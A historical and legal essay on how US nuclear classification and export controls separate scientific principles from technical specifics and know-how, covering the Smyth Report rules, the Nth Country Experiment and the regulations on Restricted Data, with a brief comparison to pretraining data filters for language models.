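# How export controls and nuclear classification separate general scientific principles from technical specifics

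## Facts of nature, technical methods and industrial skill

Since 1945 the United States has tried to leave general science open while controlling the details that turn science into weapons. It does so mainly through classification law, under which officials mark information as secret and limit who may read it, and export-control law, which requires people to get permission before they send certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners. Officials working under both have drawn the line between general principles and controlled specifics in several different ways. Companies that build AI language models now face a similar decision when they remove hazardous material from their training text.

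Governments have hidden troop movements and negotiating positions for millennia. *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist's treatise on how officials decide what to keep secret, dates widespread secrecy about weapons technology to the twentieth century. Such secrecy was unusually difficult for the atomic bomb because physicists had published much of the underlying science before the war.

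*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) reconstructs from the archives an episode at the University of Pennsylvania that shows the difficulty. In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists there set out to learn how far open sources would take them towards the atomic bomb. None had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, and none was an expert in the topics they took on. They read the prewar papers on fission and the Smyth Report, the official technical history the government had released that August, then gave one another seminars and wrote up the results as a book. In the introduction, the chairman of their physics department claimed that any physicist of any nationality could have worked all of it out from the same sources.

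Officials who reviewed the manuscript found that one chapter's discussion of weapon design broke their rules. William Hutchinson, who ran the project's declassification office, accused the writers of having seen secret reports. They replied that a figure he objected to came from the *New York Times* and that a word he objected to was in the dictionary. General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, still wanted the section removed. Hutchinson said this was because the War Department preferred potential enemies to "work out for themselves" what it contained.

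Both sides had a point. The published science did lead to the secret, but keeping the answer out of print meant that a rival would still have to spend time and labour finding it. But Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that during the review officials could hardly tell the authors exactly what to delete without revealing which of their guesses were right.

### Ridenour's kinds of secret

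The physicist Louis Ridenour had already described how such a secret differs from others, in a *Fortune* article of November 1945 and before a Senate committee in February 1946. Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* preserves both accounts. Ridenour told the senators that if he thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody could find it out unless he told them. But if he knew the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount that a bomb requires, and kept that to himself, they could still discover it by their own work. He said his silence might annoy them, but "it cannot keep you in ignorance".

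Ridenour distinguished operational secrets from scientific ones. An operational secret, such as the date of an invasion, results from a decision that the people who made it can change. A scientific secret concerns a fact of nature. The physicist L. W. Nordheim summarised the contrast in 1954: "Secrets are made by men, not by nature." Ridenour also recognised technical secrets, such as the design and performance of a new weapon. The table shows the characteristics Quist lists for operational and scientific secrets, together with what he writes about technical ones.

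| | Operational | Scientific | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Time and place of an invasion | Number of neutrons that a fission releases | Design of a new weapon |
| How long it takes to tell | A few words | Usually lengthy reports | Diffuse, like scientific information |
| Who can understand it | Almost anyone | Usually only other scientists | Usually only other technical people |
| Whether outsiders can work it out | No; the choice is arbitrary, so they must steal it | Yes, if they ask the right question | Yes, or they can find another method that serves as well |
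| Whether it can change | Yes, until nearly the last moment | No | Yes, by improvement |
| How long it lasts as a secret | Briefly; the event reveals it | Often long, because discovery may take much effort | Often long, for the same reason |

Operational secrets are easy to steal but also easy to replace. Scientific secrets are harder to steal, because a spy needs training to understand one and many pages to carry it, but the owner cannot replace a fact of nature once a rival has learned it. Until then, the difficulty of discovery protects the secret, as does any doubt among rivals about which question is worth answering. The bombing of Hiroshima removed most of that doubt. Shapin (2021) observes in *Loose Talk* that the biggest secret of the Manhattan Project was that such a weapon was possible, which the bombing immediately revealed.

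Technical information falls between facts of nature and secrets such as an invasion date. It is a method, process or device that someone chose for making a product from a fact of nature, and usually several methods would work. The owner can change the method, as with an invasion date. But a competent rival can find the same method, or another that works equally well, without stealing anything. Withholding one method therefore does not prevent a rival from getting the same result, though releasing it can spare the rival the expense of trying alternatives.

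Ridenour thought technical secrets somewhat harder to keep than operational ones because more people have to know them. Hundreds or thousands of designers, manufacturers and users have to know a weapon's technical secrets, while at first only a few staff planners need to know an operational secret.

Quist ultimately puts scientific and technical information in one class, which he calls objective, and plans and decisions in another, which he calls subjective. He groups scientific and technical information together because classifiers have to treat them in much the same way. He also finds a parallel in trade secret law, where a company can claim a trade secret in a recipe or a manufacturing process, which a competitor might discover independently, but not in the launch date of a new product. The grouping is sensible for classifiers, who want to know how long information will stay worth protecting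 and how many people must be told. It is less helpful to anyone trying to keep science open, because it does not separate facts from methods.

### Groves's three classes

Groves drew that boundary, and a further one, in testimony to the House Committee on Military Affairs in October 1945. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, he was one of the main speakers for a bill that could have kept atomic energy under military oversight. Even so, he did not claim in his testimony, which Quist reprints, that the United States owned the physics.

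Groves sorted the atomic secrets into "about three classes". One was established scientific facts, which he did not consider secret. Another was the developments beyond those facts. He stressed that most of these were answers to hundreds of separate problems, such as how to purify metals and handle dangerous products, rather than basic advances. His people had found one solution to each problem, and there were probably several. Other nations could do the same if they spent the money, labour and time, so the American advantage was "merely a case of relative speed". The largest class, he thought, was the ingenuity and skill of American workers and managers, which he did not expect any other nation to acquire quickly.

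These classes correspond closely to scientific information, technical information and know-how, which is industrial and laboratory skill that written information does not fully convey. Shapin connects know-how with a distinction the philosopher Gilbert Ryle was drawing in the same years. "Knowing-that" covers facts, theories, tables and drawings, which people can put on paper. "Knowing-how" is the practised ability to make and operate things, and Ryle held that nobody can derive it from knowing-that. If Groves and Ryle were right, a stolen report is less useful to its reader than officials tend to fear.

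The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves spoke. Espionage makes it hard to tell whether the test refuted his confidence in American skill, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a great deal of design information. Shapin adds that Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production, which suggests that Soviet engineers developed at least part of the industrial skill themselves, and fairly fast. After the spy trials of the early 1950s, American officials nevertheless concluded that secret knowledge mattered more than skill or materials.

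The three layers also explain why the United States needs export controls as well as secrecy. Quist argues that secrecy is the only protection for scientific information and can also protect technical information. It does little to stop a rival from buying machines and strategic materials or hiring people who know how to use them. A government needs other measures for that, and Quist names export controls.

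### Concealment and achievement

Ridenour recommended a different policy for each of his classes of information. For operational secrets, he recommended what he called security by concealment, which meant classifying the plan and guarding it closely. Concealing a fact of nature can only delay a rival, so for scientific information he recommended security by achievement. The country should leave its science unclassified, let its scientists and engineers read everything relevant and talk freely, and rely on them to stay ahead. For technical information, he recommended combining the two. Achievement would produce a new weapon quickly, and concealment would preserve surprise at its first use and make it harder for an enemy to prepare countermeasures.

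A committee of scientists advising Groves reached a similar view in the same month. He had appointed it, under Richard Tolman, to recommend what the Manhattan Project could release. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the resulting system, described the committee's reasoning in *Physics Today* in 1950. The members thought there were probably good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. Over perhaps twenty years, however, they thought the same control would "weaken us disastrously", since other parts of American science and industry would have to do without the results.

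The idea lasted beyond the immediate postwar years. Quist reports that in 1971 the Defense Department adopted, or at least seriously considered, a policy of not classifying scientific and technical information in fields where a lead was indispensable and the United States already had worldwide superiority. The department expected openness to attract more interest and speed progress.

Quist's comparison of rifles and nuclear weapons shows a weakness in security by achievement. Each new generation of rifle made information about older ones less sensitive, because an army with muzzle-loaders loses to an army with machine guns. But a rogue state or terrorist group could probably achieve its aims with a crude, obsolete nuclear weapon, such as a 1945 design, so staying ahead technologically does little to protect against it. Quist concludes that old nuclear weapons technology still needs protection,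 especially the technology for producing the materials.

### The legal regimes

In original classification, the first step, an authorised official decides that disclosing certain information could damage national security and assigns it a level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. In derivative classification, people mark new documents that repeat or reveal information already classified, often using a classification guide that lists by topic what is classified and at what level. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, gives 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for 2017, the last year with government-wide figures.

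As Harper noted in September 2026, the system rests almost entirely on executive orders. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. It forbids officials to classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security", but allows them to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the items together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

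Restricted Data is the main exception to the rule that executive orders govern classified information. Congress created this category in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It covers information on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified the information or removed it from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified without any official's decision. The Act had the partly conflicting aims of fostering private research for the sake of "maximum scientific progress" and controlling scientific and technical information.

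Unlike classification, export controls can cover information that is not secret. American engineers may usually share this information among themselves, but sending it to foreigners may require an export licence, which is official permission for a particular transfer. Drawings, files and conversations can all count as exports, even within the United States. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled process to a visiting foreign colleague, the law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export.

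The two most important sets of rules are the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The ITAR cover military articles and their technical data, which is the information required to design, make, operate or modify them. The EAR cover some military items as well as dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses.

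A pretraining filter is a technical procedure with no legal force. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Before this stage, they can screen the text with keyword lists or a classifier, a program that scores passages for hazardous content, and remove whatever these flag. People can still read the removed documents at their original source. Developers use the filter to control what the model learns, and researchers have begun to measure how well it works.

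### Five ways of drawing the line

The people who wrote these rules needed a test that an official, an exporter or a program could apply to an actual document. Five kinds of test recur:

- What is taught. Material that students ordinarily meet in schools and universities is free. The ITAR contain a rule of this kind.
- The setting of the research. Results are free if researchers produced them in the open, meaning to publish and having accepted no restrictions. This is the approach of the fundamental-research exclusion, which appears in a presidential directive of 1985, NSDD-189, and in the EAR.
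- The link to a specific article. Information becomes controlled when it serves to make or use a particular weapon or product. Classifiers reason in a similar way: according to Quist, the more uniquely applied information bears on weapons, the likelier they are to classify it.
- What others could discover. Officials release whatever outsiders could work out with stated people, equipment and time. Among the Tolman committee's grounds for release, as Manley lists them, was that a result was "readily obtainable by theory or minor experimentation".
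- Listed subject areas. Congress or an agency names the topics, and everything within them is controlled until someone removes it. Restricted Data works like this.

The tests can give different results for the same fact. Manley records that the Tolman committee sorted the project's knowledge of about a dozen sensitive substances into three classes. It put most of the chemistry, metallurgy and ordinary physics in the class for immediate release, and all of the technology in the two classes to be withheld. Most of the nuclear characteristics went into the middle class, to be withheld until the international situation was calmer. Those characteristics are facts of nature, like the chemistry, and a well-equipped foreign laboratory could have measured them, but the committee withheld them because they bore directly on production and weapons.

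## The Smyth Report of 1945: releasing what competent scientists could work out

Before Richard Tolman's committee met in November 1945, he and Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written a more exact independent-discovery test, which allows the release of whatever outsiders could work out for themselves. They wrote it during the war to decide what the first public account of the atomic bomb could contain.

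Manhattan Project officials began preparing for publicity in early 1944, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. They expected intense curiosity and thought that releasing selected information would make the most sensitive parts easier to keep secret. General Groves commissioned Smyth to write an administrative and scientific history, President Truman gave final approval, and the War Department released the report two or three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. In the foreword, Groves told readers that "no requests for additional information should be made" and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission faced penalties under the Espionage Act. Since Groves meant everything beyond the report to stay secret, the rules for choosing its contents also determined what stayed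 secret.

### Three pairs of conditions

Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces the rules, which consist of three pairs of conditions. An item had to meet at least one condition in each pair.

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| I. Value to readers | It is important to a reasonable understanding of what the project as a whole had done | It is of true scientific interest and likely to help scientific workers in the United States |
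| II. What outsiders know | Competent scientists already know it generally | Competent scientists could deduce or guess it from what is already known, once they know that the project succeeded |
| III. Help to a bomb-maker | It has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs | Fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year |

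An item that met neither condition in one pair could not be released, even if it met both in another. (Quist prints "or" before the third pair, but he introduces the list by saying that an item needed one condition from each. If the third pair were an alternative to the others, officials could have published something without asking whether it would help anyone make a bomb.) Tolman and Smyth also left out everything about the construction of a bomb.

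Under the rules, a new result that was useful to science and irrelevant to bombs still could not be released if outsiders neither knew it nor could deduce or guess it. But information that plainly mattered to bomb production could be released if outsiders knew or could infer it and a small group could confirm it with modest resources.

Condition III(B) defined what counted as easy to discover. Tolman and Smyth set the limit at what fifteen people could discover in one year. Without a limit, nearly everything would have qualified for release, because a competent rival can discover almost any fact of nature given enough time. The condition also limited the number of senior scientists and specified a college laboratory, which ruled out results that needed many leading physicists, a large reactor or a separation plant. A government that wanted a bomb could commit far more people and equipment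 than this, so withholding an item within these limits would have delayed it very little.

The limit of fifteen scientists working for a year had two weaknesses. The people who estimated how much work a discovery would take already knew the answer, which makes a problem look easier than it is. They also judged each item separately. Fifteen scientists might find any one of a hundred items in a year, but a report that printed all hundred would save them far more than a year, and the rules did not account for that total.

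For example, the approximate number of neutrons that a uranium fission releases meets I(A) because a reader needs it to understand why a chain reaction is possible. It meets II(A) because physicists had published estimates before the war. It fails III(A) because scientists need the figure to judge whether a bomb is possible. But university physicists had measured it with modest equipment in 1939, so it meets III(B) and passes.

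The procedure that one of the project's factories used to purify a troublesome metal is an example of the solved problems that Groves put in his second class of secrets. It meets I(B) because metallurgists would find it helpful. Outsiders could infer that the factory had produced pure metal, but they could not deduce which method it used, because several might have worked. The procedure therefore fails the second pair, which is enough to exclude it. It would probably fail the third as well, because it bears on production and factory methods are hard to discover in a college laboratory.

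These cases suggest that the rules separated scientific from technical information fairly well, though some facts of nature would still have failed the test for release. Nobody confined to a college laboratory could have learned, for example, that plutonium from reactors differed in a crucial respect from the tiny samples produced in laboratory cyclotrons. Los Alamos discovered this in 1944, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) describes in *Knowing Machines*.

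### From a budget to a list of considerations

When Groves asked Tolman for a policy covering all the project's information, the committee replaced the pairs with considerations for and against release. Quist lists eight in favour, six of which concern the advancement of science or technology, including the military side of each. The other two are that people outside the project already substantially know the information, and that it is "readily obtainable by theory or minor experimentation". The considerations against release were harm to military security, to the American position in international discussions, and to the government's patents.

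The committee kept the idea of independent discovery but dropped the numbers attached to it. "Minor experimentation" seems to mean less than a year's work for fifteen people, but each reviewer had to decide how much less. Ease of discovery had also become only one of several reasons for release, and reasons against release could outweigh it, so the committee could withhold nuclear measurements that a good foreign laboratory could repeat. It expected the relative importance of its criteria to change as general knowledge grew and the international situation developed.

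The members also considered releasing "information that cannot be kept secret" but decided that this was not a proper criterion. It differs from ease of discovery because a secret may be impossible to keep when thousands of people know it or a spy has it, even if no outsider could have worked it out. Officials who applied it would be treating their own poor security as a reason to publish. It also sets no obvious limit on which scientific information to release, since every fact of nature will come out eventually.

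Four scientists whom Groves had appointed as senior reviewers came close to reviving it nine months later, though only for science. Warren Johnson, Willard Libby, Robert Thornton and John Manley met at Berkeley in August 1946 and told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". They added that trying to do so even for a year or two was "not conducive to the national welfare". The Smyth rules let officials withhold a fact if a small group would need more than a year to discover it, but the reviewers thought a delay of that length was not worthwhile.

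Their opinion did not become the rule. In March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, told its reviewers that on certain topics they could not cite recent foreign publications as authority for declassification, so even an independent discovery abroad was not enough to release the information at home. The Army's system had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946. OSTI reports that many scientists outside the project dismissed them as insignificant.

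### What foreign programmes could take from the report

Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that the Smyth Report had much on the uranium bomb but little on the plutonium bomb. He counts the physical chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets. MacKenzie describes the report as a general account of fission, the basic principle of the uranium bomb and the processes for producing the materials. A foreign government could learn from it which processes had worked for the Americans, and so avoid spending money to find out whether they were possible.

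It is hard to say how much time the Smyth Report saved foreign programmes, because those closest to success had better sources. Klaus Fuchs had passed the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before the report was published. Britain had sent its own scientists to Los Alamos, including Fuchs. Dennis names Fuchs, who gave documents to the Soviets and worked for the British, as the common starting point of both countries' bombs.

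### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts began to talk about an "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of other states might follow. Later that decade, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran an experiment to find out whether such a state could design a bomb without secret information. It was roughly a test of how much effort independent discovery would take. According to the operating rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the aim was a credible design achieved "with a modest effort by a few well trained people".

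The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn in the spring of 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. All three had received physics doctorates in 1964 in fields remote from bomb design. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn solids under high pressure, and Selden liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken a single one-semester course from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos. At his Livermore interview, Selden tried hard to show all the nuclear physics he knew and was puzzled that the interviewer did not mind how little it was. He did not understand why until he learned about the experiment.

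They could read anything unclassified. They could also ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments, but had to specify in writing exactly what they wanted. The staff were to use only techniques from the open literature and volunteer nothing. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, explain that the overseeing committee communicated only on paper to avoid such "well known security leaks as raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". They compare its replies to those of a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way.

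Livermore expected the work to take a year, but the physicists submitted their final report in December 1966, more than two and a half years after they began. Because Dobson and Pipkorn worked only half-time, the total effort came to about three person-years, almost half of which went on writing up. The project used a fifth of the effort that Tolman and Smyth had allowed, and no senior scientists, but it took well over twice as long as they had allowed. Selden said afterwards that it was "incredible how we kept underestimating the time". The physicists wrote in their report that if they had foreseen the delay, they would have submitted the rougher kind of design they had reached by the end of 1965, so the effort required depended partly on how good an answer they wanted.

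Livermore's designers judged the unbuilt device by calculation, in what the laboratory called a hypothetical test, and announced the result in April 1967. Two of them, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique. Results from the laboratory's computer programs differed from two figures, apparently the physicists' own predictions, and Eby and Germain thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Livermore nevertheless counted the experiment a success. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the experiment, told the physicists the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

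The result supports a narrow conclusion. The organisers left out the production of nuclear material, which Dobson and colleagues call the first major technical problem. According to one of the report's appendices, the plant for making the plutonium would have cost about $60 million and employed several hundred people. The organisers also told the physicists to assume that someone could fabricate any material in any shape, which removed the problems of engineering and procurement. When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

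Other conditions made the work artificially hard. The physicists could not discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues, which Frank thought deprived them of vital feedback. Eby and Germain also noted that they had chosen the harder of the two wartime bomb types partly because it was the more appealing problem. A real government might have preferred quick results.

The three also worked inside a weapons laboratory, which may have helped them in ways nobody intended. Dobson and Selden listed every possible leak they could remember, and Frank printed the list. Once, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out before declassification, and they inferred from the commotion that the subject was important to the laboratory. They also began to speculate about a colleague's unusual paperweight, though they thought this was probably only because they had seen it at Livermore.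 They had found that asking the right questions was a major part of the task, and an insider's nervousness can reveal those questions. Norris Bradbury had feared a similar effect when officials reviewed the Pennsylvania scientists' book.

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden thought they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could work, and they had two decades of new publications on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. Other scientists had written most of these for unrelated purposes, but the publications had steadily reduced the work needed for discovery. Officials who applied the 1945 standard in 1965 would have had to release more than Tolman and Smyth did, even if the government had declassified nothing about bombs in the meantime.

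The government did not draw that conclusion. Livermore classified almost everything about the experiment except that it had taken place and had succeeded. When the Energy Department released the reports decades later, its reviewers removed even the list of published works that the physicists had read. Anyone can read those works, but the list would show which ones are useful.

### The argument from know-how

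In briefings on the experiment, Frank recalled a common postwar belief that the bomb's secret would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would think understanding was much harder to transfer.

MacKenzie and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi made the fullest case for this view in 1995. They called know-how "tacit knowledge", a concept the chemist Michael Polanyi had developed in the middle of the century, partly to argue that governments could not direct science because only practising researchers had the knowledge it depends on. MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the concept to disarmament. If building a bomb requires skill that passes from person to person, then nuclear states that stopped designing and making weapons for two generations might lose the ability, even if they kept every textbook.

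Part of their evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer wrote that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn, John Manley planned a laboratory for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, roughly seventy times the number he had planned for. The comparison is not quite fair, because Los Alamos took on tasks that the early plans had not included, such as purifying plutonium. But it should worry anyone who relies on a figure like fifteen scientists for a year, because some of the best physicists in the world had misjudged the size of a research problem in their own field.

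MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics and that experienced people had to judge when to trust the results. They said a new designer with a suitable background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and given up. The interviewees had an interest in seeming irreplaceable, particularly as the laboratories were shrinking. They were also describing advanced modern weapons, which require much finer judgement than a first crude bomb.

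Other countries' programmes give more direct evidence of whether written information is enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet Union set out simply to copy the American plutonium bomb, with Fuchs's description and Stalin's full support, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Much of that time went into building a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, so missing know-how cannot explain all of the delay. Britain is a better case. Several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb, yet its attempt to copy it also took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a significantly different design.

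Dennis adds an American example. When the government founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. But the designers had tried new designs and materials, so inexperience only partly explains the failures.

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer three objections to their own argument. People running later programmes know roughly how hard the task is, because earlier programmes have completed it. They can also acquire relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work. Finally, a state or group willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

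The Nth Country Experiment, in which three beginners with no teacher produced a credible design from published sources, is weaker as a fourth reply than it appears. The physicists needed no manual or industrial skill because the rules assumed perfect fabrication, and Livermore's staff supplied the experience needed to run their calculations. The experiment is strong evidence that outsiders can work out the principles and an approximate design on paper. It does not show how long they would need to make the object, which is the question on which MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is strongest.

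Dennis takes a position between the two. He argues that a programme without know-how will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. He also observes that equipment can come to replace skill. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now a laboratory can buy a machine. Nuclear programmes have found it harder to replace skill with equipment. Iraq was among the most successful buyers of nuclear equipment before the 1991 Gulf War, yet its engineers still needed time to learn to operate what they had bought, and when the war ended they had not solved all the problems of producing the material or designing the weapon.

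## Restricted Data: nuclear information that is secret from its creation

While Tolman's committee was choosing which Manhattan Project results to release, Congress was working out how to control atomic information in peacetime. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes a bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced on 20 December 1945. It would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to separate the two and dropped the distinction. The Act that became law in August 1946 controlled the whole subject and relied on officials to release the harmless parts.

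Concern about espionage also pushed Congress towards strict control. Members doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 protected atomic information well enough, and early in 1946 they learned that Soviet agents had been seeking it in the United States and Canada. According to Wilson (2021) in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of the subject, General Groves leaked the news of the Canadian spy ring while a congressional committee was working on the bill. Wilson writes that Restricted Data might never have existed without that leak.

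Congress also had a more principled reason. According to Quist, it concluded that atomic weapons, power and science were largely inseparable. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and a physicist who measures how neutrons behave in uranium helps designers of both reactors and bombs.

### The definitions of 1946 and 1954

Congress replaced the 1946 Act in 1954, when President Eisenhower wanted American companies and friendly countries to build power reactors. The new Act changed the definition of Restricted Data only slightly, but it changed the test for releasing information more.

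| | 1946 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All data concerning their manufacture or use | All data concerning their design, manufacture or use |
| Materials | Production of fissionable material | Production of special nuclear material |
| Energy | Use of fissionable material to produce power | Use of special nuclear material to produce energy |
| Test for release | Publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security | Publication would pose no "undue risk" to the common defense and security |

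Both definitions begin with "all data concerning", so they cover facts as well as methods, and the data need only have some connection with the subject. The number of neutrons that a uranium fission releases is a fact of nature, but it falls within the definition because it concerns the use of nuclear material to produce energy. People may discuss it freely because officials have declassified it. Neither definition has an exception for basic research or for results that outsiders could easily discover. Officials may treat these as reasons to declassify an item, but only after they have reviewed it.

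The definitions also cover information produced by foreigners. The 1954 Act has a procedure for removing information about other countries' atomic programmes from the Restricted Data category. Quist points out that this implies the information was in the category to begin with.

Quist calls the 1946 test for release severe. Almost any useful fact about reactors might help an adversary a little, and so adversely affect American security. Under the "undue risk" test, officials can accept a small danger for a benefit. The U.S. Code also requires them to review Restricted Data continuously for items they can release. It directs them to permit and encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" needed for scientific and industrial progress and for public understanding. The 1946 Act mentioned only scientific progress.

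The government could also share the information without publishing it. The 1954 Act let officials move data about the military use of weapons into a category later named Formerly Restricted Data, which soldiers could read with ordinary military clearances. Despite its name, that information is still classified. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission also began issuing permits that let companies read Restricted Data that had civilian uses.

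### Secrecy before anyone decides

Unlike ordinary information, which is classified only when an official acts, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it until an official declassifies it. In Quist's interpretation, the government can declassify Restricted Data but has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data. He quotes Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for an Energy Department contractor, who thought the words "born classified" gave his profession "unanswerable authority".

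The order matters most when officials have not reviewed a discovery, because ordinary classification leaves it open while the Atomic Energy Act leaves it secret. The Act does not forbid making such a discovery, but it does forbid sharing it with people who are not authorized to receive it. Quist notes that a scientist without a security clearance could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

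The argument for this arrangement is that a new discovery may be too important to leave unprotected until an official notices it. An episode from 1940, which Quist describes in the same chapter, supports this argument. Physicists in the United States found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons for graphite to work well in a reactor, and they withheld the result from publication. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The American result was a simple physical measurement, the kind of basic science that McMahon's draft would probably have left unrestricted. No official had classified it. In April 1940 an admiral attending the government's uranium committee had suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing.

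This episode is good evidence that a fact of nature can be worth keeping secret and that officials may be slow to see it. But the physicists acted without a statute, and they withheld a few papers when Germany was an obvious danger. Their success does not show that a peacetime government should presume an entire field secret.

Early critics found that presumption primitive. Two commentators whom Quist quotes compared the Act to the behaviour of a tribe that walls in a fearsome image of its war god and purifies the image's attendants, for fear that an enemy will steal or copy it. Their underlying objection was that Congress had treated possessing the information as if it were possessing the weapon. Robert Oppenheimer, according to Wilson, wanted controls that focused more on nuclear materials than on knowledge in documents. The Nth Country Experiment later gave his position some support, since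 its physicists had a credible design but no material to build it with.

Others object to the government's power over private citizens. In a review of Wellerstein's book, the Federation of American Scientists, which has long campaigned against excessive secrecy, calls the classification of privately generated information "constitutionally questionable". A magazine raised that question in court in 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*, but the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

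### How regulation narrows the statute

The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's powers over this information, published its first regulation on classifying and declassifying it at the end of 1997. The department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) revised and reorganised the rules, which now appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. RD is Restricted Data, while FRD and TFNI are classified information that officials have moved out of that category.

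Under section 1045.70, new information must meet two conditions before the director of the department's Office of Classification can classify it as Restricted Data. It must fall within the statutory definition, and its unauthorised release must "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk" to the common defense and security. The director must also check that nobody is using classification for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a violation of law, sparing an agency embarrassment or restraining competition. The director then consults a list of presumptions and weighs seven criteria.

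Four of the criteria concern harm. The director considers whether the information would

- help others develop countermeasures or otherwise jeopardise American weapons,
- significantly assist potential adversaries with nuclear weapons, weapons materials or other military uses of nuclear energy,
- assist terrorists, or
- damage foreign relations.

The department added the terrorism criterion in 2018. It does not contain the word "significantly", so help to a terrorist may count against release even if the same amount of help to a foreign government would not.

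Two criteria concern the benefits of publication. One is its value to the public, including through discussion, education and economic growth. The other is its value to government programmes, which might save money or gain public acceptance.

The remaining criterion is whether the information is so widely known, or so "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", that classifying it would make people doubt the classification system. This resembles the independent-discovery test in the Smyth rules, but its purpose is to protect the system's credibility. It is also narrower, because a result that takes months of laboratory work is hardly "readily apparent".

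Under the regulation, the director cannot classify information if significant doubt remains about the need to classify it, so someone has to find that secrecy is necessary. The statute instead keeps new information secret until officials determine that they can publish it without undue risk. When the evidence supports neither finding, a new item is secret under the statute but unclassified under the regulation.

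Quist, writing about an earlier version of the doubt rule, questioned whether the Act allows officials this discretion. If Restricted Data is secret from its creation, the director can only recognise it, and another official has to declassify it. In practice, he explains, reviewers decide whether new information fits the definition and, if it does, whether the department can declassify it immediately. The result may usually be the same, but his objection matters if officials release something because they are unsure about it, which the Act does not explicitly allow.

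### What separates the matched pairs

Section 1045.80 lists six areas of information that the department presumes to be Restricted Data and fourteen that it presumes to be unclassified. Several subjects are divided between the two lists.

| Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science, including physics, chemistry, engineering and materials science | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives, current or retired | Whether the information describes a weapon |
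| Physical and chemical properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure | Material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion that are "principally useful only" for weapon design and analysis | The conditions, and whether anyone else has much use for the result |
| General descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced, and the theory of operation | Details of the critical steps or components | The level of detail, and how much the process depends on it |
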